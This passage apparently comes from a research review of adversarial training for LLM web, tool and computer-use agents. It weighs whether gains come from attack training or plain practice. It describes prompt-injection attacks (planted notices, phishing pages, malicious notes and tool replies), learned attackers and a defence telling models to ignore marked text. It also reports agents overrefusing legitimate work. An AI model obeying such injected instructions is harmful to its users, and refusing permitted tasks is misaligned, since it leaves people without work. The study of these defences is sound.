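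The attack training does not account for all of those 5.3 points. The attack-free stage raised the attacked score to 54.34%, so 6.27 of the 9.41 points came before the agent had seen an injection. Retention also rose during that stage, reaching 71.9% after the second of its three rounds, slightly higher than the finished agent's.

One possible reason ordinary practice makes an agent more resistant is that attacks use up actions. The agents reached the 12-action limit in 3.7% of clean runs but in 13% to 17% of runs against the learned attackers, so an agent that wastes fewer actions has more left if an attack diverts it. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family that had none of this training, scored 78.22% clean and 56.96% under attack, retaining 72.8% of its clean score. This fits the idea that general skill at these forms helps an agent finish them under attack, though the model's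 developer may have trained it against injections.

The gain under attack can't be divided into one share for practice and another for the attacks, because either training stage can supply much of the same improvement. The agent gained 6.27 points under attack from the first stage alone and 8.97 from the adversarial stage alone. Those gains sum to 15.24 points, but the two stages together produced only 9.41. Crediting practice with 6.27 of those points would leave 3.14 for the attacks, while crediting the attacks with 8.97 would leave only 0.44 for practice. The clean gains nearly do add up, with 4.44 points from the first stage alone, 1.78 from the second alone and 6.44 from both.

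Hashmi and colleagues say that the first stage "buys capability" and the second "buys robustness". The clean scores support the claim about capability. The claim about robustness is harder to defend, because the first stage, which had no attacks, also raised the score under attack by more than six points. They acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The agent without the first stage also had an untrained task writer, went through three rounds instead of six, and didn't receive a matched amount of computation.

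Hashmi and colleagues didn't train a matched control for the second stage, so it's unclear whether the last two clean points came from the attacks or from three more rounds of practice.

During the second stage, the clean score rose from 63.3% to 86.7% on calculations such as invoice totals, and from 83.0% to 86.7% on tasks that apply a rule to a record. Scores on the other three types of task fell. If training against attacks had taught the agent to track instructions, tasks with several corrections in a set order should have been among the first to improve, but they got worse. More practice at calculation is a simpler explanation, though there were only 20 calculation tasks.

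### An unfamiliar attacker

The three attackers in the table came from the same training as the agent, so a gain against them could partly reflect familiarity. Hashmi and colleagues also used Kimi-K3 as an attacker, a much stronger model that took no part in the training. It reduced the untrained agent's score to 23.00% and the fully trained agent's to 30.72%.

Retention against Kimi-K3 rose from 30.7% to 37.8%. The better clean score alone would have added only about two of the 7.72 points, so most of the gain came from the agent keeping more of its performance under attack. This is better evidence of resistance than the results against the familiar attackers. However, the comparison covers only the untrained agent and the versions from the second stage. The first of those versions already had 6.67 of the 7.72 points, and some or all of that gain may have come from the earlier attack-free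 practice.

Kimi-K3 also attacked more often, requesting an injection in at least 95% of runs, compared with 67% to 81% for the learned attackers. The scores against the learned attackers therefore include many runs without an attack. Among runs with a requested injection, the average score was 41.8% for the untrained agent, 46.5% after the first stage and 49.5% at the end.

Even the fully trained agent failed more than two thirds of its tasks against an attacker limited to one notice. The attacker, Kimi-K3, also didn't train against the agent, and one that did might be more effective.

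### Noise, the judge and a real browser

The 6.44-point clean gain amounts to about ten more completed forms out of 150. A single score on that many tasks has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and 50 of the tasks are close variants of eight parent tasks, so the sample is less varied than 150 unrelated tasks would be. Still, the number of forms the agent completed in all three test runs rose from 95 to 108, which suggests a real improvement.

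The effect of the second stage is less certain. Its 3.14-point gain under attack is close to the standard deviation between test runs, which was 2.93 points for the agent that had finished only the first stage. Most of the gain was against one attacker (5.78 points, compared with 1.11 against another). In the last round, 48 clean runs changed from failure to success and 33 from success to failure, a split that chance could plausibly produce.

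The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, supplied the rewards during training and also graded the test, so the agent could have learned what this judge accepts. The judge also read the same pages as the agent, including the injections, which could have influenced its grades. Debenedetti and colleagues graded AgentDojo with programs to avoid this risk. Hashmi and colleagues found that the Qwen judge sometimes approved wrong arithmetic. In one task, it accepted answers of 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct total was 21,042. Such mistakes are a particular concern for the second stage, where the largest clean gain was on calculations.

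Hashmi and colleagues tested the first stage by putting the same 150 forms in a real Chromium browser. A program checked the submitted values, the protected fields and the forbidden buttons. With no attack present, the success rate rose from 25.56% before training to 44.44% after the first stage, and the share of correctly filled fields rose from 52.5% to 73.2%.

The gain was much larger in the browser than in the simulator, where the same training added 4.44 points, but scores in the browser were far lower. A lenient judge doesn't seem to explain most of that difference in scores, because the judge approved only 31% of the untrained agent's browser runs. The simulator is also less strict than a browser. For example, it accepts badly formed commands and can display a value that the agent never entered.

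In the browser runs, the share in which the agent never submitted the form fell from 16.2% to 2.0% after training, but about half of all runs still ended with a wrong value in a submitted form. The agent got much better at submitting the form and somewhat better at filling it in correctly, which are general skills that help with or without an attacker.

The browser test makes the first stage's capability gain fairly convincing. But Hashmi and colleagues didn't run the second-stage agents in the browser, and every score under attack comes from the simulator. The browser test also used the same 150 forms, so it can't show whether the agent improved at other kinds of web work. Benchmark overlap could explain part of the gain measured without attacks.

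### Two other web agents trained with an attacker

An earlier project has the kind of control that AdvSim2Real lacks. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARLAS, which trains an agent and an attacker together. The attacker inserts text into web pages to make the agent reveal private details such as a password. Both models first imitate successful runs of larger models, then train with reinforcement learning. To stop the agent from forgetting old defences, ARLAS trains it against every earlier version of the attacker. The agent loses a point if it fails the task, even if the private data stay safe, so it is penalised for refusing to act.

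Wang and colleagues also trained a version only to complete tasks, with no attacker. The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, on web tasks that were not in its training. The attack success rate is the average over four attackers.

| Training | Clean score | Score against the strongest attacker | Retention | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 15% | 39% | 19% |
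| Tasks only | 59% | 26% | 44% | 19% |
| ARLAS | 56% | 35% | 63% | 12% |

Practice explains the agent's gain on clean tasks, those with no attack, since its score on them rose 21 points after training without an attacker and 18 after training with one. Training without an attacker also raised the agent's score against the strongest attacker from 15% to 26%, but didn't improve the average attack success rate. Adding the attacker to training raised the score against the strongest attacker by another nine points and reduced leaks, but left the clean score about three points lower.

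The strongest attacker trained alongside the ARLAS agent, which probably makes the agent's result against it look too good. Against the other three attackers, average retention was 90% for the untrained agent, 76% for the agent trained only on tasks, and 88% for the ARLAS agent. In these cases, the attack training seems to have prevented most of the decline that training on tasks alone would have caused.

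The gains were also much smaller on AgentDojo, which has different tasks and attacks. ARLAS raised the score under attack from 24.4% to 25.8%, while training on tasks alone lowered it to 21.4%. This would be expected if the large gains from practice on web tasks depended on overlap between the training and test tasks.

*Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (DMAST; Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to agents that read both a page's text and a screenshot of it. The same 12-billion-parameter Gemma model went through three stages of training. It first imitated a larger model. It then learned from attacked pages paired with the correct action and a short piece of reasoning that discussed only the user's task. Finally, it was trained with reinforcement learning against an attacker.

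The middle stage is close to direct training in instruction tracking, but its effect on ordinary work is unknown because the main results count completed tasks only with an attacker present. On unseen tasks from MiniWob++, a set of small web exercises, the attacked score and the rate of data leaks changed as follows:

| After each stage | Attacked score | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.0% | 18.9% |
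| Imitation | 19.5% | 16.8% |
| Task-focused reasoning | 23.3% | 15.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 10.8% |

Most of the rise in completed tasks came from the first two stages, and more than half of the fall in leaks came from the last. As with ARLAS, an agent could get much better at finishing tasks under attack while getting only slightly better at protecting private data. The task-focused reasoning may have helped, but that stage also gave the agent more correct actions to imitate. Liu and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

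On 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, which has more realistic websites, the agent's score under attack rose from 6.2% to 10.2%. That is about four tasks, which is within the margin of error. Leaks fell much more clearly, from 41.2% to 21.4%. A security prompt without any training reduced leaks further, to 8.2%, but the agent then completed only about three tasks in a hundred.

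## A tool-using agent trained on tasks written by an attacker

The attacker in AdvSim2Real could only add one notice to a form-filling task. In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026), the attacker wrote the whole task, including the user's request, the tools and their replies. The agent trained on these tasks became much harder to attack, and its score on ToolHop, a benchmark without attacks, more than doubled. But half of the training tasks started from harmless requests, and Wang and colleagues didn't train an agent on those alone, so it's unclear how much the other half contributed to the ToolHop gain.

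### How the attacker writes a task

The attacker and the agent both start as Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The attacker first learns the task format from about 20,000 examples, half of them hostile. In the main training, it receives a seed (a scenario, an intent and a list of tools) and turns it into a complete task. The agent then works on the task by calling the simulated tools and reading their output.

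ARLAS trained its agent only against instructions planted in web pages. The hostile tasks here cover six kinds of attack. A malicious instruction may be in the user's request or in a tool's reply. A tool's description may exaggerate what the tool can do, or a source may contain false information that leads the agent to take a harmful action. Some requests are simply harmful, and others use false authority or urgency to pressure the agent.

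Of the 12,000 seeds, 6,000 are harmless. For these, the attacker is prompted to leave the tool definitions unchanged and keep the task safe.

### A reward for being safe and finishing the job

Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the record of each attempt and makes two separate judgments. The agent earns +1 for behaving safely or −1 for behaving unsafely, and +1 for completing the legitimate part of the task or −1 for failing to. Its reward is the sum of the two. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report, and the report contains an instruction to email it to an outsider:

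| What the agent does | Safety | Completion | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary and sends nothing | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Writes the summary and sends the email | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Refuses the whole task | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sends the email and writes no summary | −1 | −1 | −2 |

An agent that refuses everything therefore scores no higher on such a task than one that obeys everyone. If the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal gets the full score of 2.

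The agent attempts each task eight times, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's average reward. The same rule applies to the harmless seeds, which make up half of the total. The attacker isn't supposed to add an attack to these, so its main way to increase its reward is to write a harder task.

An attacker rewarded for every failure can also write tasks that nobody could complete. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) describes an early solution, which rewards the task designer when one agent fails a task that a second agent can do. AdvSim2Real instead gives the task writer the highest reward when the model succeeds about half the time. *SPICE* (2025), which trains a model on questions drawn from documents, does the same.

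Wang and colleagues keep the simple reward but change how much each task counts. The attacker writes five tasks from each seed. If s is the standard deviation of the agent's eight rewards on a task, then

weight = 1 + 0.5 × (s − average s) / (largest distance of any s from the average)

Suppose that on the first task, half of the attempts earn 2 and half earn −2, so s is 2. On the next three tasks, half earn 2 and half earn 0, so s is 1. On the fifth, every attempt earns −2, so s is 0. The average s is 1, and the weights are 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5.

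These weights multiply the updates of both models. The agent learns nothing from the fifth task at any weight, because all eight attempts earned the same reward. But that task earned the attacker its highest reward. Training standardises the attacker's five rewards by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives 1.89 for the fifth task and 0.17 for the first. After weighting, these become 0.94 and 0.26. The attacker's strongest incentive is still to write hopeless tasks, but it is half as strong as before.

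Variation in reward is only a rough guide to what the agent can learn, because an inconsistent judge would also make the rewards vary. *Tool-R0* (2026), which describes a similar way of training tool users, warns that difficulty estimated from repeated attempts may not match how much a model can learn from a task.

### The agent became safer

Wang and colleagues compared the full method with the original model and with an agent trained against a fixed attacker. The fixed attacker kept writing new tasks but didn't learn from the results, and the agent's training didn't use task weighting.

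| Test | Original model | Fixed attacker | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: ASR | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| AgentHarm: harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| MCP Security Bench: ASR | 60.4% | 38.6% | 31.3% |
| AgentDojo: ASR | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| AgentDojo: attacked score | 53.6% | 61.4% | 66.5% |

Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 cases in which an agent might act or respond unsafely. AgentHarm consists of openly harmful requests, and MCP Security Bench tests attacks delivered through tools and their descriptions. Ordinary practice at tasks is unlikely to explain such large falls in ASR, because training an agent on tasks alone in the ARLAS experiments didn't change its average ASR.

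The last two rows are harder to interpret. Between the fixed attacker and the full method, AgentDojo's ASR fell by about three cases in 629, while the attacked score rose by five points. Most of that gain probably came from the agent doing office tasks better rather than resisting attacks better. Wang and colleagues don't report a clean score for AgentDojo, so retention can't be calculated.

The agent is also far from secure. On 100 seeds kept out of training, the final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original model and 49.8% of the time against the final agent.

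### Scores on harmless tasks

ToolHop (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025) has 995 questions that each need a chain of three to seven tools. To answer one of them, the agent has to identify the inventor of a particular oil engine, find his date of birth, and then work out which day of the week that was. In ALFWorld, the agent has to find and move objects in a house described in text. Wang and colleagues used 109 of its tasks, in a version from *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) in which every action is a function call. BFCL-V3, the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right function with the right inputs.

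| Version | ToolHop | ALFWorld | BFCL-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.84% | 30.28% | 66.13% |
| Spotlighting (prompt only) | 25.76% | 32.13% | 66.08% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (filter only) | 23.05% | 31.08% | 66.01% |
| Fixed attacker | 39.43% | 30.89% | 66.73% |
| Full method | 48.04% | 43.72% | 65.98% |

The model trained with the full method answered about 260 more ToolHop questions than the original model, far more than chance would explain. It also completed about 15 more ALFWorld tasks. That gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain because a score on 109 tasks has a margin of error of about nine points. Its BFCL-V3 score didn't improve, so the training didn't make the agent better at every kind of tool use.

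The gains on ToolHop and ALFWorld came from different parts of the training. Of the 26.2 points gained on ToolHop, training against the fixed attacker added 17.6, letting the attacker learn added only 0.6, and weighting the tasks added 8.0. On ALFWorld, the fixed attacker added 0.6 points, letting it learn added 5.8, and weighting the tasks added 7.0.

### Do harder tasks explain the gains?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's challenging tasks taught the agent to plan and use tools. The ALFWorld results support this somewhat, because the score rose only when the attacker was learning to write harder tasks. The ToolHop results support it less, because two thirds of the gain came from training with an attacker that never learned.

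Other research makes the suggestion plausible. *From Failure to Mastery* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on tool tasks that were deliberately hard but contained no attacks. The model's score rose from 6.88% to 20.42% on web search and memory tasks that were not in its training, taken from a later version of the Berkeley leaderboard.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model*, tested the effect of difficulty more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmless tasks with simulated users and tools, and adjusted the difficulty to the agent's performance. Its score on the multi-turn part of the same leaderboard rose from 39.88% to 46.38%, but reached only 41.50% when they kept the difficulty at the maximum throughout. Hard tasks helped mainly when the agent was ready for them, which is also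 the idea behind weighting tasks by how much their outcomes vary.

*J-Zero* (2026) describes almost the same combination as AgentSafeEvo, but with no safety element. Its task writer gets a higher reward when the model scores badly, and the model trains on the tasks where its results vary most. If Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, the attacker improved ordinary performance because it wrote good exercises, and a harmless task writer might have done as well.

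### The missing comparison

The paper doesn't report reinforcement learning on the 6,000 harmless seeds alone, so its results can't separate the effect of learning to resist attacks from the effect of practice with tools. The appendix describes three baselines: Spotlighting, Prompt Guard 2 and the fixed attacker. The first two involve no training. The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, change whether the attacker learns and how the tasks are weighted, but none of them removes the hostile seeds.

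A good control would train the agent on harmless seeds for the same 120 steps, with the task writer still learning and the weighting still on. If scores on ToolHop and ALFWorld improved just as much, the attacks contributed nothing to those gains. A second control with a fixed task writer would show how much of the gain came from harder exercises and how much came from practice of any difficulty.

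The nearest available substitute is *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which trained the same Qwen3-8B model on tool tasks without attacks. Training raised the model's ToolHop score from 28.54% to 38.93% with long reasoning switched off, but the score barely changed with reasoning on, going from 40.70% to 40.50%.

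Practice without attacks can thus produce a ten-point gain on ToolHop, though it doesn't always. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 21.84% in Wang and colleagues' evaluation, about 19 points below the 40.70% that Ye and colleagues measured with reasoning on. The higher figure is an average that includes a test in which the model must answer without tools. When the model had to use tools, it scored 46.43% with reasoning on, only slightly below AgentSafeEvo's final 48.04%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different settings, but it suggests that Qwen3-8B could already do much of what ToolHop tests, and that part of the training gain came from learning to work within Wang and colleagues' setup.

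Spotlighting provides more evidence of this. It puts markers around each tool's reply and tells the model not to obey anything inside them. With spotlighting, the ToolHop score rose by 3.9 points, or about 39 questions, even though ToolHop contains no attacks. Prompt Guard 2, a filter that passes harmless text through unchanged, moved the score by 1.2 points, which gives a rough idea of how much the score varies by chance. The markers may have helped the model see where each reply began and ended. They may also have helped it keep track of the question, so the result is compatible with instruction tracking too.

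The training tasks also resemble ToolHop's questions. Both require a sequence of tool calls in which every input comes from the user's request or an earlier reply, and this holds for the attacker's hostile and harmless tasks alike. Models can fail ToolHop's questions because of how they call tools as well as how they reason. In the original ToolHop tests, two mid-sized Qwen2.5 models called several tools at once on 70% and 75% of questions, making up inputs they didn't have yet, and scored about 25%. A larger model in the family did this on 4% of questions and scored 45%. An agent that learned to wait for each reply would gain a lot on ToolHop and little on BFCL-V3, where many tasks need only one step.

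Benchmark overlap explains the ALFWorld result less well, because exploring a house is less like the training tasks. BFCL-V3's flat score isn't strong evidence against a general gain in tool use. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) reports that another kind of attack-free training raised Qwen3-8B's multi-turn score on the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL) by only 0.9 points, while its score on a test of customer-service conversations rose by 3.5.

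### The safest version was not the most capable

The task weights can apply to the attacker's updates, the agent's updates or both. Wang and colleagues tried each combination:

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench: ASR | MCP Security Bench: ASR | ToolHop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning attacker, no weighting | 22.91% | 32.89% | 40.07% | 36.70% |
| Only the agent's updates weighted | 15.52% | 34.92% | 40.63% | 34.25% |
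| Only the attacker's updates weighted | 14.13% | 28.47% | 40.80% | 29.05% |
| Both weighted (full method) | 17.84% | 31.25% | 48.04% | 43.72% |

Weighting only the attacker's updates produced the lowest ASR on both safety tests. The agent trained this way scored 29.05% on ALFWorld, slightly below the untrained model and almost 15 points below the full method. If one skill, such as keeping track of instructions, caused both the safety and capability gains, the safest agent should have been among the most capable.

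The low ASR may partly reflect overrefusal. MCP Security Bench has a second measure that combines resisting the attack with completing the task. The full method scored higher on that measure, 46.0 against 43.0, despite its higher ASR. We would expect this if the agent with the lower ASR was abandoning more legitimate tasks, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often either agent refused harmless requests.

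The weighting also had a strange effect on capability. Weighting only one model's updates added less than a point on ToolHop and lowered the ALFWorld score, while weighting both models' updates added eight points on ToolHop and seven on ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues think that using the same weights for both models coordinates the attacker's choice of tasks with what the agent is learning. That could be true, but the table may also reflect differences between training runs. They averaged each score over three runs, but these seem to be repeated tests of one trained agent, since the untrained model also has three runs. Training a second agent with the full method would show whether 48.04% and 43.72% are typical.

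## A computer-use agent trained to continue safely and to refuse

Wang and colleagues always trained AgentSafeEvo's agents on a mix of harmless and hostile tasks, so the effects of the two kinds are hard to separate. A September 2026 project called SCOPE comes closer to doing this for different kinds of safety training data. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one agent on different mixtures of data for the same number of steps. Some mixtures included demonstrations of working around a hazard, and some included refusals. The refusals produced nearly all of the improvement in measured safety but did not improve ordinary performance. Ordinary performance was highest with the demonstrations, which improved measured safety only slightly.

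A computer-use agent operates a desktop computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Kang and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and measured its ordinary skill on OSWorld, a set of 361 tasks in programs such as a browser and a spreadsheet. The model is far behind the most capable ones. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), several recent models have reportedly scored above the human level on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark.

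### Adding a hazard and keeping the goal

Every hazardous task in SCOPE starts as an ordinary one that a program can grade. In one example, the agent has to enter a formula in an employee timesheet, display the result to two decimal places and save the file. Language models write the instruction, the starting file and the grading program. Another model then produces a correct file and some nearly correct ones. Kang and colleagues keep the task only if the program gives zero to the starting file, full marks to the correct file and less than full marks to every nearly correct one. In the timesheet task, a file that meets only one of the two requirements scores 0.5.

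They then add a hazard that the agent can avoid, without changing the user's goal or the grading program. The hazards are deceptive pop-ups, malicious on-screen text, phishing pages, login details for an unrelated site, and notes with added malicious instructions. For a phishing task, they replace the official website with a local imitation. The agent can still finish the task by typing the real address into the address bar, but it triggers the hazard if it clicks or types anything on the fake page.

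The score for a run is

score = task completion × safety

Task completion scores range from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 if the agent never triggers the hazard and 0 otherwise. A second program checks for this after every action, because an agent could trigger the hazard and later undo the visible damage. An agent that gives up also scores badly, since the task is still possible.

### 460 demonstrations and 81 refusals

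The ordinary training data are 2,199 successful runs by a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Plus. Kang and colleagues also built 914 hazardous tasks and kept 460 runs in which the agent recognised the hazard and still finished the job. In one of these, the user asks the agent to carry out a task described in a note, and someone has added a malicious command to the note. The agent closes the note, opens Chrome and blocks website notifications, as the user wanted. Training on runs like this is close to training instruction tracking directly.

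The remaining 81 of the 2,740 training examples, or 3%, are refusals that Kang and colleagues selected by hand. In these, the agent stops because the user asks for something harmful or because there is no safe way to do what the user wants. Like DirectRefusal's examples, they give the model no practice at ordinary tasks.

### What each mixture changed

Kang and colleagues measured safety on OS-BLIND, a benchmark introduced in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). It has 300 tasks in which the user's request sounds harmless but carrying it out can cause harm. Attack avoidance is 100% minus the attack success rate.

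| Training data | OSWorld success | OS-BLIND attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3.5-9B) | 41.80% | 5.00% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe continuation | 53.19% | 13.00% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.48% | 67.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.21% | 66.70% |
| All three | 49.72% | 66.30% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.17% | 64.30% |

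Ordinary demonstrations alone raised the agent's OSWorld score by 7.2 points, nearly as much as the 7.9 points gained by the "all three" version. Comparing only the original model with the "all three" version could therefore make the capability gain look like a result of safety training. Attack avoidance rose by 61.3 points in the "all three" version, but by just five tasks out of 300 with ordinary demonstrations alone. Being good at desktop work evidently doesn't make an agent good at avoiding attacks. Qwen3.7-Plus, which supplied the ordinary demonstrations, scores 73.33% on OSWorld and 5.00% on OS-BLIND.

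Adding safe continuation to the ordinary data raised OSWorld success by 4.16 points, or 15 tasks, and attack avoidance by 19 tasks. Adding refusals instead lowered OSWorld success by two tasks and raised attack avoidance by 183. Refusals therefore improved measured safety far more than safe continuation did, without raising capability. As with AgentSafeEvo, this is evidence against a single skill causing both improvements.

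Kang and colleagues also replaced the safe-continuation data with extra refusals. The resulting agent avoided attacks about as often as the "all three" version but completed about 23 fewer OSWorld tasks. Overrefusal is a likely cause, though they don't report how many of the lost tasks ended in a refusal.

The last row adds reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks with no hazards, where only completing the task earns a reward. OSWorld success rose by about 16 tasks, and attack avoidance fell by six. Because this training never rewards refusing, it could have erased the refusals, but they mostly remained, at least within the limit of 100 rounds.

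### Is the 4.16-point gain real?

A score near 50% on 361 tasks has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 361) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

For the difference between two independent scores, the margin is about 7.3 points, so a gain of 4.16 is well within it. But both versions of the agent attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison is more precise. McNemar's test makes this comparison, and for a net gain of 15 tasks it gives

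15² / (tasks gained + tasks lost)

The result passes the usual threshold of 3.84 only if fewer than 59 tasks changed outcome in either direction. Kang and colleagues don't report how many did.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran several other agents three times on each OSWorld task. One of them, Kimi 2.5, succeeded in 50.8% of its runs but solved only 35.7% of the tasks all three times. Those figures imply that two runs of the same agent would disagree on between 55 and 109 of the 361 tasks. Kang and colleagues used a low temperature setting, which makes a model's output less random, so their agents may have varied less. But results can vary even at temperature 0, where a small Qwen model succeeded in 29.3% of runs and solved 16.6% of tasks every time. Two differently trained models would probably disagree more often than two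 runs of one model, so chance could plausibly account for the 15 tasks.

Kang and colleagues list a single random seed for the fine-tuning and report no repeated runs. Repeated runs matter for gains of this size. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks and found that an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

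The mixtures contain one partial replication, because Kang and colleagues added safe continuation to the data both with and without refusals. It raised OSWorld success by 4.16 points without refusals but by only 1.24 points, or four or five tasks, with them. Either the refusals cancelled most of the benefit or much of the original gain was luck. The effect of refusals on attack avoidance is far more secure, at 61 points without safe continuation in the mixture and 53 points with it.

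Even a real gain might not come from learning about hazards. SCOPE's training tasks use OSWorld's file format, and the agent sees and controls the same kind of desktop in training and testing. Some of the 7.2-point gain from ordinary demonstrations could therefore come from the training tasks' similarity to the benchmark, and Kang and colleagues tested ordinary skill on no other benchmark. Every mixture shares this advantage, but each safe-continuation run is also a complete demonstration of an OSWorld-style task. Adding 460 of these runs gave the agent 21% more examples to learn from in the same number of training steps.

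The matched control would replace those 460 runs with runs on the same tasks without the hazards. SCOPE makes this easy, because every hazardous task started as an ordinary one. If OSWorld success rose just as much, the hazards would have contributed nothing to the increase.

### What attack avoidance counts

In one OS-BLIND task, the user asks the agent to renew a lease by copying personal details into a web form, but the form is on a phishing site. In another, the user asks the agent to add feedback from a text file to a student's essay, but the feedback is abusive. An attack succeeds if the agent causes the harm that the task's designers described. A language model judges this for most tasks, and it agreed with human experts 97.6% of the time in Ding and colleagues' check on one agent.

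The judge is reliable, but the attack-avoidance score combines different outcomes. It counts an attack as avoided if the agent finishes the task safely or refuses, but also if the agent clicks the wrong thing or runs out of actions before reaching the harmful step. Ding and colleagues describe an agent, OpenCUA-72B, that was supposed to follow an email's instructions to turn off the computer's firewall. It read the command correctly, then typed a different one that installs a media player. The attack failed because the firewall stayed on, but the agent showed no sign of recognising the danger. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their safety score combines these outcomes.

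A very cautious system can therefore beat SCOPE on this measure. MirrorGuard, a defence that monitors an agent's reasoning and actions, raised another small agent's attack avoidance to 84% but refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks. In another benchmark, *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), the base model most resistant to attack refused 45% of legitimate requests in Chinese.

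SCOPE's "all three" version still completed about half of OSWorld, so it doesn't refuse everything. But OSWorld has no added hazards, so an agent that stopped work whenever it saw a suspicious pop-up could do well on both benchmarks without learning to close the pop-up and carry on.

OS-BLIND may also understate the benefit of the safe-continuation data. There is no safe way to paste abuse into a student's essay, so the agent has to decline at least that part of the request, and the 460 demonstrations don't teach it to decline. Pop-ups are a fairer test because SCOPE's training included them and an agent can usually ignore them and continue. They account for 50 of the 300 tasks. The version trained on ordinary tasks and safe continuation avoided harm in only 39 of the 300, so it must have failed at least 11 of the pop-up tasks. OS-BLIND's pop-ups may be harder than those in training, because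 a language model writes each one to fit the task in progress.

Ding and colleagues report a helpful second measure, the attempted rate, which is the share of tasks in which the agent goes ahead without an explicit refusal in at least one of three runs. On 13 tasks with malicious code hidden in a software project, Claude 4.5 Opus avoided harm in four but consistently refused only one. Kang and colleagues don't report this rate for SCOPE or say whether they followed Ding and colleagues' rule that harm in any of three runs counts as a successful attack. If they ran each task only once, SCOPE's scores look too good compared with those of other agents, though comparisons between its own mixtures would still be fair.

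The attempted rate doesn't show whether an agent that went ahead was careful or lost. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, partly addresses this by excluding runs where the agent lacked the skill to reach the hazard. It also reports how often the agent resisted the attack and finished the user's task.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests desktop agents on tasks much like SCOPE's training tasks. It adds hazards to OSWorld tasks, keeps the original instructions and success checks, and leaves a safe way to complete each task. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains other history that the agent must not delete. The test includes only tasks that the paper's agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete without the hazard, so failures are unlikely to be due to a lack of basic skill.

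The agent completed 28 of the 45 hazardous tasks safely and 17 unsafely. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added a second model to review each action before the agent took it. Unsafe completions fell to 15, and the other two runs ended with the task unfinished. The attack-avoidance score would rise from 62.2% to 66.7%, although the agent still completed only 28 tasks safely. The same kind of test on SCOPE's different mixtures would show whether the 460 demonstrations taught the agent to work around hazards. Neither OSWorld nor OS-BLIND can measure this.

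## Agents that became more robust and less useful

Many agents get worse at ordinary work when developers train them to resist attacks. SCOPE's agent completed fewer desktop tasks after training on extra refusals, and refusal training substantially reduced reasoning models' capability. But agents can also lose ordinary skill when training rewards them only for finishing the user's task, so refusals in the training data can't fully explain the decline.

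### Fewer office tasks after adversarial training

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, to resist injections and then measured their AgentDojo scores without attacks. The training tasks came from AgentDyn, a related benchmark. Two existing automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, generated the injections, and the researchers kept those that had fooled the undefended model. They also built a third attacker.

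They used each collection of injections to train agents in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the agent learned to repeat what the undefended model had done on the same task with no injection present. With reinforcement learning, the agent received a reward of 1 if it completed the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. Both methods also included some tasks with no attack.

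| Source of injections | Qwen3-4B: fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B: reinforcement learning | Llama-8B: fine-tuning | Llama-8B: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 61.86% | 61.86% | 40.21% | 40.21% |
| RL-Hammer | 49.48% | 54.64% | 15.46% | 29.90% |
| PISmith | 53.61% | 60.82% | 16.49% | 25.77% |
| PIPETTE's attacker | 58.76% | 59.79% | 29.90% | 35.05% |

AgentDojo has 97 tasks, each worth about one percentage point, so a score of 60.82% is one task below the undefended Qwen3-4B and isn't evidence of a loss. Llama-8B completed 39 tasks before training and only 15 (15.46%) afterwards, a drop far too large to be chance.

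These losses are surprising because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and the two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files. Practice on tasks similar to a benchmark's can raise a clean score, but these agents had practised similar work and got worse at it.

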